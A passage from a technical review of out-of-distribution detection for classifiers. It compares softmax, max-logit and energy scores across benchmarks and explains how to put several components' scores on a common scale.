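If the correct class has the highest probability, the step raises the energy score, unless all classes are tied. If the classifier is wrong, the step usually lowers the score. With two classes, the rise is largest when the correct class's probability, p_y, is 0.75, and it shrinks to zero as p_y approaches 1.

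Now suppose the first class is correct 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. The average change is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.44 = 0. Once the probabilities match the frequencies, further training steps no longer raise the energy score on average. The score rises while the classifier does better on the training inputs than its probabilities imply, as happens while a network is fitting its training set.

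Clear labels can therefore matter more than frequency for the energy score. Suppose half of a two-class classifier's training images are of one kind and are labeled at random. The best probabilities for these images are 0.5 and 0.5. If the average logit is zero, their energy score is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the lowest possible, even though they are the most common kind of image in the data.

A training step on one input also changes the logits of other inputs. When a step updates the last layer's weights for a training input with features h, the logits of an OOD input with features h′ change in proportion to h·h′. This product is never negative in networks whose features are all non-negative, as they are in many networks. The more features an OOD input shares with the training inputs, the more its logits move in the same direction as theirs.

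The energy score therefore only ranks inputs within one component. It may separate ID from OOD inputs well, but this has to be tested. The score's absolute level is not a density.

### Models trained as densities

Grathwohl and colleagues added log p(x) to the training objective, which supplies the missing term for log Z. They did not claim that ordinary training produces a good density. Their training generates images by repeatedly changing pixels in the direction that raises the energy score, with some random noise. It then raises the scores of real images and lowers those of generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was 92.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary one.

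Liu and colleagues compared that model's log density with the energy score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The figures are AUROCs:

| OOD dataset | Log density, trained as such | Energy score, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 67% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% |
| CelebA (faces) | 75% | 78% |

The energy score did better where there is less justification for interpreting it as a density. The networks also differed in other ways, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap, but the score's good results are not evidence that it measures density.

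In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of training energy-based densities on images and tables of measurements. Using the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, they compared these methods with an ordinary classifier's energy score and with normalizing flows, which are networks of invertible steps that give an exact density. On average, the three methods beat the classifier's energy score by 36% to 63%. They had no consistent advantage over the flows, with differences of +11.9%, +4.3% and −4.3%.

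The results behind this average differ widely between tasks. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the ordinary classifier's energy score reached 62.8%, compared with 58.3% for the flow and 50.5% to 56.0% for the three density models. On the two datasets of tabular measurements, the classifier's energy score reached only about 33%, while the flow reached 94% and 99%. A good density model therefore may not tell similar kinds of objects apart well, and the energy score of a classifier that does so can still fail badly on other data.

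Adding the classification loss to the density training improved detection of natural OOD data by 30% on average but worsened detection of noise, constant images and wrongly scaled inputs by 12%. With more weight on the classification loss, the model's density grew exponentially with distance from the training data, whereas a real density must fall off far from the data. Elflein and colleagues got a larger improvement on natural images, 54%, by fitting the densities to a classifier's features instead of the pixels, which suggests that the features mattered more than the density objective.

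### Fit, depth and the length of the features

How closely a network fits its training data directly affects the level of its scores. With 10 classes, an average logit of zero and equally likely wrong classes, the formula for the average logit gives an energy score of 6.1 for an input with a loss of 0.01 and 8.2 for one with a loss of 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss adds about 2.1. The network classifies both inputs correctly, so accuracy doesn't reflect the difference.

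Depth matters partly because an early exit usually fits the training labels less closely than the last layer does, which lowers its scores. An early exit also has its own features and class vectors, and the size of the logits depends on both. Doubling the length of the feature vector h doubles every logit, apart from its bias term.

Normalization layers, which rescale features inside a network, also affect the level of a component's scores. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether these layers had adjustable scaling factors. In all five pairs, the average logit and the length of the logit vector grew substantially less in the model with adjustable factors.

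Some training methods fix the length of the feature vector or the logit vector. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) normalizes the features during training to counter overconfidence. Other methods can normalize the logits. If the logit vector always has length 10 and there are 10 classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is 9.49 and the others are −1.05. The energy score is then 9.49, and further training cannot raise it by making the logit vector longer.

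If the detector keeps the normalization when it computes scores, only the direction of the vector can distinguish inputs. If it removes the normalization, the scores again depend on the vector's length, and their level may be very different from the level during training.

### Offsets between classes

The level can also differ between classes of the same component. If a classifier has learned the correct probabilities, its logit for each class includes the logarithm of that class's share of the training data, which raises the logits of common classes relative to rare ones. Shah's dataset contains 4,826 images of apple scab and 1,184 of powdery mildew. Without a correction, a picture of mildew would have an energy score about log(4,826/1,184) = 1.4 lower than an equally typical picture of scab, so a single threshold would flag mildew more often. Shah sampled the rarer classes more often during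 training, which should remove most of this offset.

If an output is never the correct answer, every training example lowers its logit, as *A Deafening Silence* (2026) explains for language models. Under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink along with the output's probability. Under Adam, steps that always point in the same direction stay close to the full learning rate until the gradient becomes tiny. With a learning rate of 0.001, the output's bias can therefore fall by about 1 over 1,000 steps. This hardly affects the energy score while another output has a much larger logit, but it lowers the average logit and hence the score at high temperatures.

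### Scaling logits and shaping activations

Several methods improve detection by changing a trained network's logits or features, which also changes the scale of the score. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) multiplies all logits of an input by a factor S before computing the energy score. The paper's algorithm computes S by dividing the sum of all features by the sum of the strongest few percent, then squaring the ratio. The paper's description in words omits the squaring.

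Suppose the features of an ID input sum to 100 and its strongest features sum to 25. Then S = (100/25)² = 16, and scaling raises an energy score of 15 to roughly 240. If the strongest features of an OOD input sum to 40 out of 100, then S = (100/40)² = 6.25, and a score of 12 rises to roughly 75. In a plot for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scaling changes the range of energy scores from about 10–30 to about 0–800. A threshold that suits the unscaled scores would accept nearly every input after scaling.

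Related methods change the features instead. ReAct clips unusually strong features, which tends to lower the scores. ASH removes weak features and can rescale the rest, and SCALE only rescales. On the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet as ID data, the results for a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | FPR95, near OOD | FPR95, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 26.3% |
| ASH | 62.0% | 16.9% |
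| SCALE | 59.8% | 16.5% |
| Logit scaling | 59.3% | 16.9% |

*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the energy score itself by a factor computed for each input. The factor is the sum, over all feature channels, of a clipped statistic such as the channel's mean or maximum. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the version that uses means reduced average FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4%. Because the size of the factor depends on how many channels the network has, the scores of two architectures can differ greatly for this reason alone.

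Multiplying by a factor of this kind also makes a single component's ranking of inputs depend on the arbitrary zero point of its logits. Suppose input A has an energy score of 10 and a factor of 1, and input B has a score of 8 and a factor of 1.2. The products are 10 and 9.6, so A ranks higher. If every logit were 10 higher, the products would be 20 and 21.6, and B would rank higher. Centering the logits before multiplying might therefore improve detection when the average logit has drifted, and is worth testing.

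### Fine-tuning with energy margins

Training can also set the level explicitly. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier on ID data together with auxiliary OOD data, using two target levels. Let a be the minimum energy score they want for ID inputs and b the maximum for OOD inputs. They add to the usual loss 0.1 times

average over ID inputs of max(0, a − score)² + average over OOD inputs of max(0, score − b)².

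An ID input incurs a penalty only if its score is below a, and an OOD input only if its score is above b. Shifting all logits now changes the loss, so the level is no longer arbitrary. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference between ID and OOD scores. The difference could be stable, but the scores did not settle at fixed values.

Their paper states the margins in terms of free energy, as m_in = −a and m_out = −b. Its main text lists candidates of −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out, but these ranges are swapped. The loss creates a gap only if m_in is lower than m_out, and the appendix reports the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both.

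The two images from the earlier saturation example show the effect of the error. The CIFAR-10 image has an energy score of 11.19, and the house number has a score of 7.11. With a = 23 and b = 5, their penalties are 139.5 and 4.5, so training pushes the scores apart. With the values swapped, a = 5 and b = 23, neither image incurs a penalty. The version of this loss in pytorch-ood uses the same signs as the paper but sets both margins to −1 by default, so users need to choose their own.

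With the correct margins, fine-tuning reduced average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, with little change in classification error. The auxiliary OOD data came from a large, diverse collection of small images. A component with less suitable auxiliary data may improve less.

Margins from one model need not suit another, because the original scores may have a different level. Shah therefore set m_in and m_out to the median free energies that the leaf classifier gave to held-out ID images and held-out auxiliary OOD images. The auxiliary data came from ImageNet-O, a collection of 2,000 photographs that tend to mislead ImageNet classifiers. The results for the energy score were:

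| OOD dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 51.6% | 93.8% | 99.5% | 30.6% |
| Textures | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 23.1% |
| Flowers | 40.4% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 21.2% |

Accuracy averaged over the five classes fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. After fine-tuning, one leaf image had an energy score of 9.4 and one flower image had a score of 1.4. Under Liu and colleagues' margins for CIFAR-10, that leaf would still have incurred a large penalty for scoring below 23. Shah did not report a run with the original margins, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from refitting them.

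The MSP baseline's AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in Shah's results table but 58% in the text. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the sign of the score were reversed in one of them. Both are close to chance, so the improvement from fine-tuning is large either way.

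## Choosing a score on the evidence

Anyone with a trained classifier can compute the MSP, the max logit and the energy score from the same logits and keep whichever works best. The energy score has a much less clear advantage in tests on newer networks than it appeared to have in 2020. The best choice also depends on whether the detector should catch the classifier's mistakes.

### The original comparison on CIFAR-10

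Liu and colleagues compared the MSP and the energy score on a WideResNet, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The six OOD datasets contained textures, house numbers and scenes:

| OOD dataset | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
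| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

Compared with the softmax score, the energy score lowered average FPR95 by 18 percentage points but raised average AUROC by only one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

These results are compatible because FPR95 describes a single threshold and AUROC covers all of them. Subtracting AUROC from 100% gives the average share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as the ID acceptance rate runs from 0% to 100%. For Textures, this share is 11.5% with the MSP and 14.8% with the energy score. The energy score accepts fewer textures at an ID acceptance rate of 95%, so it must accept more at some lower rates.

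AUROC and FPR95 can rank two scores differently, even with just ten ID and ten OOD inputs. With score A, suppose five OOD inputs outscore the weakest ID input and none outscores any other ID input. Five of the 100 pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC is 95%. A threshold that accepts all ten ID inputs also accepts those five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. With score B, suppose two OOD inputs outscore four ID inputs each and the other eight outscore none. AUROC is worse, at 92%, but FPR95 is better, at 20%.

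The MSP probably behaves like score A. It gives low scores to ID images that resemble two known classes, and the threshold must be low enough to accept most of them. If the deployed detector will accept 95% of ID inputs, FPR95 is the more relevant measure. If users can tolerate more false alarms, the energy score's advantage may shrink or reverse.

### Results on ImageNet

Shijo and colleagues tested all three scores on six classifiers with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The figures are averages over six OOD datasets, with the MSP first, then the max logit, then the energy score:

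| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.7 / 74.8 / 73.9% | 77.8 / 80.3 / 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6 / 83.2 / 83.6% | 75.0 / 66.4 / 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9 / 79.1 / 76.0% | 56.8 / 55.9 / 63.7% |
| ViT | 85.9 / 83.2 / 81.4% | 45.2 / 39.9 / 40.9% |
| Swin | 83.7 / 83.6 / 82.2% | 54.2 / 47.9 / 48.7% |
| EVA | 88.0 / 87.6 / 86.9% | 40.9 / 36.6 / 34.8% |

The MSP had the highest AUROC on every network except MobileNetV3, but the lowest FPR95 only on ResNet-50d. On the last three networks, which are transformers, the energy score had a worse AUROC than the MSP but a better FPR95, as it did on Textures in the CIFAR-10 test.

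Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, used the OpenOOD benchmark to compare their combined detector with 15 others. Averaging their results within the near and far groups gives these AUROCs:

| Network | OOD data | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | near | 76.0% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | far | 85.2% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| RegNet | near | 82.6% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| RegNet | far | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
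| ViT-B/16 | near | 73.5% | 68.3% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | far | 86.0% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| Swin-T | near | 76.8% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Swin-T | far | 86.3% | 84.8% | 81.3% |

They compute FPR95 with OOD as the positive class, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Shijo and colleagues. On the ViT-B/16, FPR95 was 67% for the MSP and 89% for the energy score.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, propose a change to a network's features before scoring, and they tested the unmodified MSP and energy score as baselines. Their ImageNet results, averaged over five far OOD datasets, were:

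| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 87.0% | 65.5% | 59.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 87.5% | 64.6% | 53.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 71.3% | 61.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 74.3% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 50.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.5% | 75.6% | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| Swin-B | 81.8% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 78.5% |

Either score can perform much worse than the other, depending on the model. Replacing the MSP with the energy score raises AUROC by 13 percentage points on ConvNeXt-B and lowers it by 19 on Swin-B.

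The max logit is a compromise between the energy score and MSP, because it equals the energy score plus log MSP. When both scores rank an ID input and an OOD input in the same order, the max logit does too, so its AUROC can differ from theirs only through the pairs on which they disagree. On the ten networks that Shijo and colleagues and Gursoy and Mansard tested, the max logit was never the worst of the three by either measure.

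Both papers also tested GEN, a form of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities. GEN had a higher average AUROC than all three simpler scores on all ten networks except MobileNetV3. On the ViT-B/16, its AUROC averaged over near and far OOD data was 83.8%, compared with 79.8% for the MSP. GEN needs only the outputs that the classifier already produces, so it is worth adding to any comparison.

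### What predicts the winner

In these results, the type of network is the best predictor of which score does better. The three papers contain 16 ImageNet comparisons of the MSP and the energy score. The MSP had the higher average AUROC on all six transformers, while the energy score had the higher average on all but three of the ten convolutional networks (ResNet-50d and the two EfficientNets). However, the energy score had the better FPR95 on three of the four transformers for which the papers use the usual definition of FPR95.

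It is less clear which property of a transformer matters. Hassan and colleagues attribute the weak results of many detectors on newer networks partly to layer normalization and to smoother activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. ConvNeXt-B has both layer normalization and GELU, yet the energy score far outperformed the MSP on it.

Their own experiment also suggests that the activation function does not determine which score is better. They trained a ResNet-18 with four different activation functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the energy score beat the MSP by both measures in all eight cases. With GELU, using the energy score instead of the MSP reduced FPR95 from 49.2% to 21.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.9% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. The reductions were similar with ReLU, the traditional choice, from 58.4% to 35.6% and from 80.4% to 70.9%.

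The training recipe may matter more than the architecture. The energy score beat the MSP on ResNet-50 but lost to it on ResNet-50d, a slightly modified version of the same network. Accuracy does not explain the difference either. ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 classify similar shares of ImageNet test images correctly (77.2% and 77.9%), but the energy score won on MobileNetV3.

Label smoothing is one plausible part of the recipe. It trains the classifier to give the correct class a probability of about 90% instead of 100% and to spread the rest evenly. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1. Without label smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Label smoothing might therefore lower the energy scores of well-fitted ID inputs and bring them closer to those of OOD inputs. This is a guess, because none of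 these comparisons changes label smoothing while keeping the network the same.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer an explanation based on the features. In some trained networks, the features of each class cluster tightly around one point, and these points line up with the class vectors of the last layer, a pattern called neural collapse. They found it in a VGG-13, a convolutional network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The correct logit is then much larger than the others on ID images, which makes both the max logit and the energy score reliable. A vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned showed weaker collapse. The two networks differed in both architecture and training, so we can't separate their effects from this comparison.

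The number of classes affects the size of the difference. With many similar classes, a classifier may spread its probability over several of them even for an ordinary ID image, which lowers the MSP. This predicts a larger advantage for the energy score as classes are added. Results from Liu and colleagues for the WideResNet and from Hassan and colleagues for the ResNet-18 with ReLU support this by AUROC but not by FPR95:

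| Network | Classes | Gain in AUROC from energy | Reduction in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 10 | 1.0 points | 18.0 points |
| WideResNet | 100 | 4.0 points | 6.8 points |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 2.9 points | 22.8 points |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 7.0 points | 9.5 points |

The ImageNet classifiers all have 1,000 classes and still disagree about the winner, so the number of classes cannot settle the choice by itself.

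The choice of score also depends less on whether the OOD data is near or far than on the network. In Gursoy and Mansard's results, three of the four networks each have one score that does better on both near and far data. On the fourth, ResNet-50, the energy score leads by 4.2 points on far data and is level with the MSP on near data. Hassan and colleagues also found the two scores almost level on ResNet-50 with the near dataset NINCO, where the AUROC was 79.9% for the MSP and 79.7% for the energy score. A builder who expects mostly near OOD inputs should therefore not rely on an advantage measured on far data such as textures or house numbers.

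### Rejecting the classifier's mistakes as well

An OOD benchmark counts every accepted ID input as a success, including those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and receives 1,000 ID inputs. A detector that accepts 950 of them (95%) accepts at least 150 of the classifier's 200 mistakes, because only 800 inputs are classified correctly.

In many applications, a wrong prediction is harmful whether the image was ID or OOD. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) therefore defines a different task, in which the detector should accept only ID inputs that the classifier gets right. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as OOD data. The energy score beat the MSP at ordinary OOD detection because it gave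 higher scores to misclassified ID images. It was no better than the MSP at separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, and it was worse at separating correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones.

The following invented figures show how this can happen. Both detectors use a threshold that accepts 760 of the 800 correctly classified inputs:

| Inputs | Total | Accepted with MSP | Accepted with energy |
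|---|---|---|---|
| ID, classified correctly | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| ID, misclassified | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| OOD | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The energy score accepts 88% of ID inputs and the MSP accepts 84%, while both accept 40% of OOD inputs, so the energy score looks better as an OOD detector. But 160 of the 920 inputs it accepts (17.4%) lead to a wrong answer, compared with 120 of 880 (13.6%) for the MSP.

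Accepting an OOD input may do more harm than accepting a mistake. Xia and Bouganis weight each accepted mistake by β and each accepted OOD input by 1 − β, then divide the total by the number of accepted inputs. If β is 0.2, this weighted average is 0.055 for the MSP and 0.061 for the energy score in this example. The gap narrows because the two scores differ only in how many mistakes they accept. Xia and Bouganis also found that detectors' relative performance changes with the share of OOD inputs, which the builder can rarely know in advance.

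The MSP is better than the energy score at catching mistakes because training fits the softmax probabilities to the frequencies of the labels. The largest probability is therefore an estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct, though often an overconfident one. The energy score rises when a second class's logit rises, even though this makes a mistake more likely.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier confirmed this advantage on more data. They trained or fine-tuned their two networks on four ID datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and ranked about 20 scores by how the error rate among accepted inputs changes as the detector accepts more inputs. On both networks, the MSP and other scores based on the softmax probabilities were in the leading group for catching misclassified ID images.

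They also tested OOD detection separately, comparing OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. On the VGG-13, the energy score and the max logit were still among the best scores for near OOD data, so accepting misclassified ID images cannot be the only reason the energy score does well. On the transformer, the best scores instead used gradients or feature reconstruction.

### Doubt about the label

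Li, Lu and colleagues object to this whole family of scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish them, so it may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane shares some of those features. Its logits reflect uncertainty about which known label fits, not about whether the input came from the training distribution.

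This mismatch leads to two kinds of error. The first involves ambiguous ID inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Human annotators have listed all the labels that apply. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of objects outside the 1,000 classes, AUROC was only about 60%.

Second, classifiers are highly confident on some OOD inputs. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labeled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labeled real trucks. With larger ImageNet classifiers, the MSP, the max logit, the energy score and entropy all detected images of striped textures little better than chance. Over 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for each of the other three scores.

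The problem also appears with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its ID data. With sentence pairs from image captions as OOD data, FPR95 was 95.6% for the MSP and 95.0% for the energy score, while random scores would give 95%. With pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, FPR95 was 82.6% for the MSP and 88.3% for the energy score.

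The energy score is open to the same objection, because it too depends only on the softmax probabilities when the average logit is the same for every input.

Xia and Bouganis give a partial answer for some applications. If the aim is to avoid wrong predictions, mistaking an ambiguous ID input for an OOD one does little harm when the classifier would have misclassified it anyway. This addresses only the first kind of error, so a dog that the classifier confidently calls a truck is still accepted.

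Li and colleagues consider several proposed remedies and find limits to each:

- **Training on auxiliary OOD data.** This improved detection on most of their benchmarks for a CIFAR-10 classifier. But accuracy on ID classes whose images had changed in style or quality fell by more than 10%. Liu and colleagues saw little change in classification error after fine-tuning with energy margins, but their figure is for ordinary test images.
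- **Adding a class for everything else.** A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, recognized bottles and cans as OOD. It failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
- **Measuring disagreement between plausible models.** More ID data makes plausible models agree with each other, but it does not make OOD inputs disappear. In their test, detection became worse as the training set grew.
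- **Using larger models.** This helps, but slowly. They took features from a very large vision model and trained a linear classifier to separate ID images from ImageNet-OOD using labeled examples of both. Its AUROC was still below 95%.

They treat the remaining error in the last test as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better. But the broader objection holds, and it explains why no formula applied to the logits can be reliable for every kind of OOD input, although such a formula can be useful for many of them. The energy score's AUROC of 95.7% on far OOD data with RegNet is a good result for a score that takes almost no computation.

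Both scores are also weak at detecting images deliberately altered to fool the classifier, so neither is a defense against someone trying to mislead it. Gursoy and Mansard slightly altered ImageNet images with ten methods designed to fool the classifier and tested how well each score distinguished them from unaltered images. On the four networks, average AUROC ranged from 58% to 61% for the MSP and from 55% to 70% for the energy score.

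### A decision procedure

1. **Decide what to reject.** If the detector should also catch the classifier's mistakes, start with log MSP, which avoids the MSP's rounding ties. Judge the candidates by the cost of wrong answers among accepted inputs. If only OOD inputs matter, treat all the scores as equal candidates.
2. **Compare the scores on the actual network.** Save the logits once and compute log MSP, the max logit, the energy score and GEN from them. Published results for a similar architecture are not a substitute, as ResNet-50 and ResNet-50d show.
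3. **Use OOD data like the data expected in practice.** Include near OOD inputs, and report each dataset separately. Compare the scores at the ID acceptance rate that the detector will use, and check AUROC as well. With 1,000 OOD images, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of one point is no reason to prefer a score.
4. **If no OOD data is available, make some from ID data.** Shijo and colleagues average pairs of training images from different classes and also sample unlikely feature vectors. They use these artificial inputs to decide which logits should count for or against an input. As few as 1,000 training images were enough. The kind of artificial data matters, however. On ResNet-50d, their method had an FPR95 of 71.3% with both kinds, 72.4% with averaged images alone and 95.4% with sampled features alone.
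5. **If no test is possible, use the max logit for OOD detection.** It is rarely the best of the three simple scores by a wide margin, but it avoids the worst results of the other two. For catching mistakes, use log MSP.
6. **Check whether the best score is good enough.** If it still accepts half of the OOD inputs that matter, switching between these scores is unlikely to solve the problem. The detector then needs other information, such as distances between features or training examples of the OOD inputs it should catch.

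## Putting components on a common scale

Components that each detect OOD inputs well can still perform badly under one threshold if their scores differ in level or spread. The usual remedy is to use ID data to transform each component's scores before comparing them with the threshold.

### What a single raw threshold costs

Suppose components A and B each handle half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs. Their energy scores follow normal distributions:

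| Component | ID mean | OOD mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In both components the ID and OOD means are three standard deviations apart, so A and B are equally good detectors.

With separate thresholds, each component can accept 95% of its own ID inputs. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the thresholds are

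- A: 12 − 1.645 × 2 = 8.71
- B: 7 − 1.645 × 1 = 5.36

Each threshold is 1.355 standard deviations above its component's OOD mean, and 8.8% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Each component therefore accepts 8.8% of its OOD inputs.

A single raw threshold with the same overall ID acceptance rate is about 5.71. This is 3.14 standard deviations below A's ID mean but only 1.29 below B's, so it rejects 0.1% of A's ID inputs and 9.9% of B's, an average of 5%. It is slightly below A's OOD mean, so A accepts 55.7% of its OOD inputs. B accepts 4.3%, and the overall OOD acceptance rate is (55.7% + 4.3%)/2 = 30%.

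Subtracting each component's ID mean centers both ID distributions on 0 and moves the OOD means to −6 for A and −3 for B. The threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs overall is now −2.61. This is 1.31 standard deviations below the ID mean for A but 2.61 for B, so B accepts too many OOD inputs. Dividing by the standard deviation as well gives both components the same score distributions, with ID scores centered on 0 and OOD scores on −3. A single threshold of −1.645 then gives the same result as the separate thresholds.

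| Scores under the single threshold | ID rejected, A | ID rejected, B | OOD accepted, A | OOD accepted, B | OOD accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 9.9% | 55.7% | 4.3% | 30.0% |
| ID mean subtracted | 9.6% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 35.0% | 19.8% |
| Also divided by standard deviation | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

AUROC within each component is 98.3% in all three rows, while the pooled AUROC rises from 91.0% to 96.8% and then 98.3%.

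Scores can differ in this way even when they should already share a scale. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, analyzed brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without. Each of 15,443 locations had a z-value for the difference between the groups. Where there is no real difference, the z-values should in theory follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A standard analysis of all the locations flagged 198, nine of them in the back half of the brain. It was designed so that, on average, at most 10% of flagged locations would be false findings. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged 281 locations in the front and none in the back.

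The z-values in the back half were centered about 0.35 lower than those in the front, so the theoretical scale did not fit both. Separate cutoffs alone did not solve this problem. Most of the 198 locations were in a band toward the front where all the z-values were shifted upward. When Efron estimated the mean and spread of the ordinary values in that band from the data, none of its 1,956 locations stood out. Similarly, the MSP's fixed range does not remove the need to measure each component's ID scores.

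### Subtracting the mean

The simplest transformation is

aligned score = score − mean ID score of the component.

Lin and colleagues subtract the mean energy score at each exit of their image network and call the result the adjusted energy score. They argue that subtracting the mean removes the constant log Z, which differs between exits. The adjusted score is then the difference between the input's log density and the average log density for that exit, under the density that the exit's logits define.

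This requires only an estimate of one mean per component. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating it on the ID test set, but a separate calibration set is better because it keeps the test independent. The method is exact if the components' scores differ only by a constant, as when one network's logits are higher by the same amount for every input. It fails when the spreads differ, as they do for A and B, because removing log Z does not equalize them.

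### The z-score

The z-score corrects the spread too:

aligned score = (score − mean ID score) / standard deviation of ID scores.

It aligns two components exactly if multiplying one component's ID scores by a positive number and adding a constant gives them the same distribution as the other's. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) applies it to scores from the layers of a generative model, because the layers' scales differ too much to add the raw scores.

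The z-score fixes only the mean and standard deviation. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, point out that it ignores skewness, heavy tails and multiple peaks. This matters because the threshold lies in the lower tail, where two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can differ greatly. Consider three components whose ID scores all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One has a normal distribution, one has a long exponential tail toward low scores, and one has the mirror image of that tail, toward high scores:

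| Shape of ID scores | ID rejected at −1.645 | ID rejected at −2.326 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Long tail toward low scores | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Long tail toward high scores | 0% | 0% |

The component with a tail toward high scores never rejects an ID input at these thresholds, because its lowest possible ID score is −1. The shape of the tail matters more as the target for false alarms gets stricter.

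Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use z-scores so that one threshold can serve several image domains. They use a single diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and represent each new domain with about 100 ID images. They score a test image by a softened version of its distance to the nearest reference image, then standardize that score with the mean and standard deviation of the reference images' own scores. They state that ID scores then roughly follow a normal distribution in every domain, but standardizing does not change a distribution's shape.

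Using the same images as both references and calibration data can also cause more false alarms on new ID images than expected. Each reference image is at distance zero from itself, so its score will look more typical than a new ID image's unless the calculation excludes it from its own comparison. The method's average AUROC over 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets is 93.7%, but this does not test the common threshold, because z-scores leave each pair's AUROC unchanged.

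### Median and median absolute deviation

A few bad calibration inputs, such as corrupted or mislabeled images, can distort both the mean and the standard deviation. A more robust version is

aligned score = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the ID scores from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normal.

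The nine calibration scores 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a mean and median of 7, a standard deviation of 1.15 and a MAD of 1. If an error turns the 9 into 90, the mean rises to 16 and the standard deviation to 26.2, but the median and MAD stay the same. The error changes the z-score of a suspiciously low score of 3 from −3.5 to −0.5, so the detector would probably accept it. With the median and MAD, its aligned score is −2.7 with or without the error.

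Min-max scaling, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, is even more fragile than the z-score. After the error, it squeezes eight of the nine scores between 0 and 0.035.

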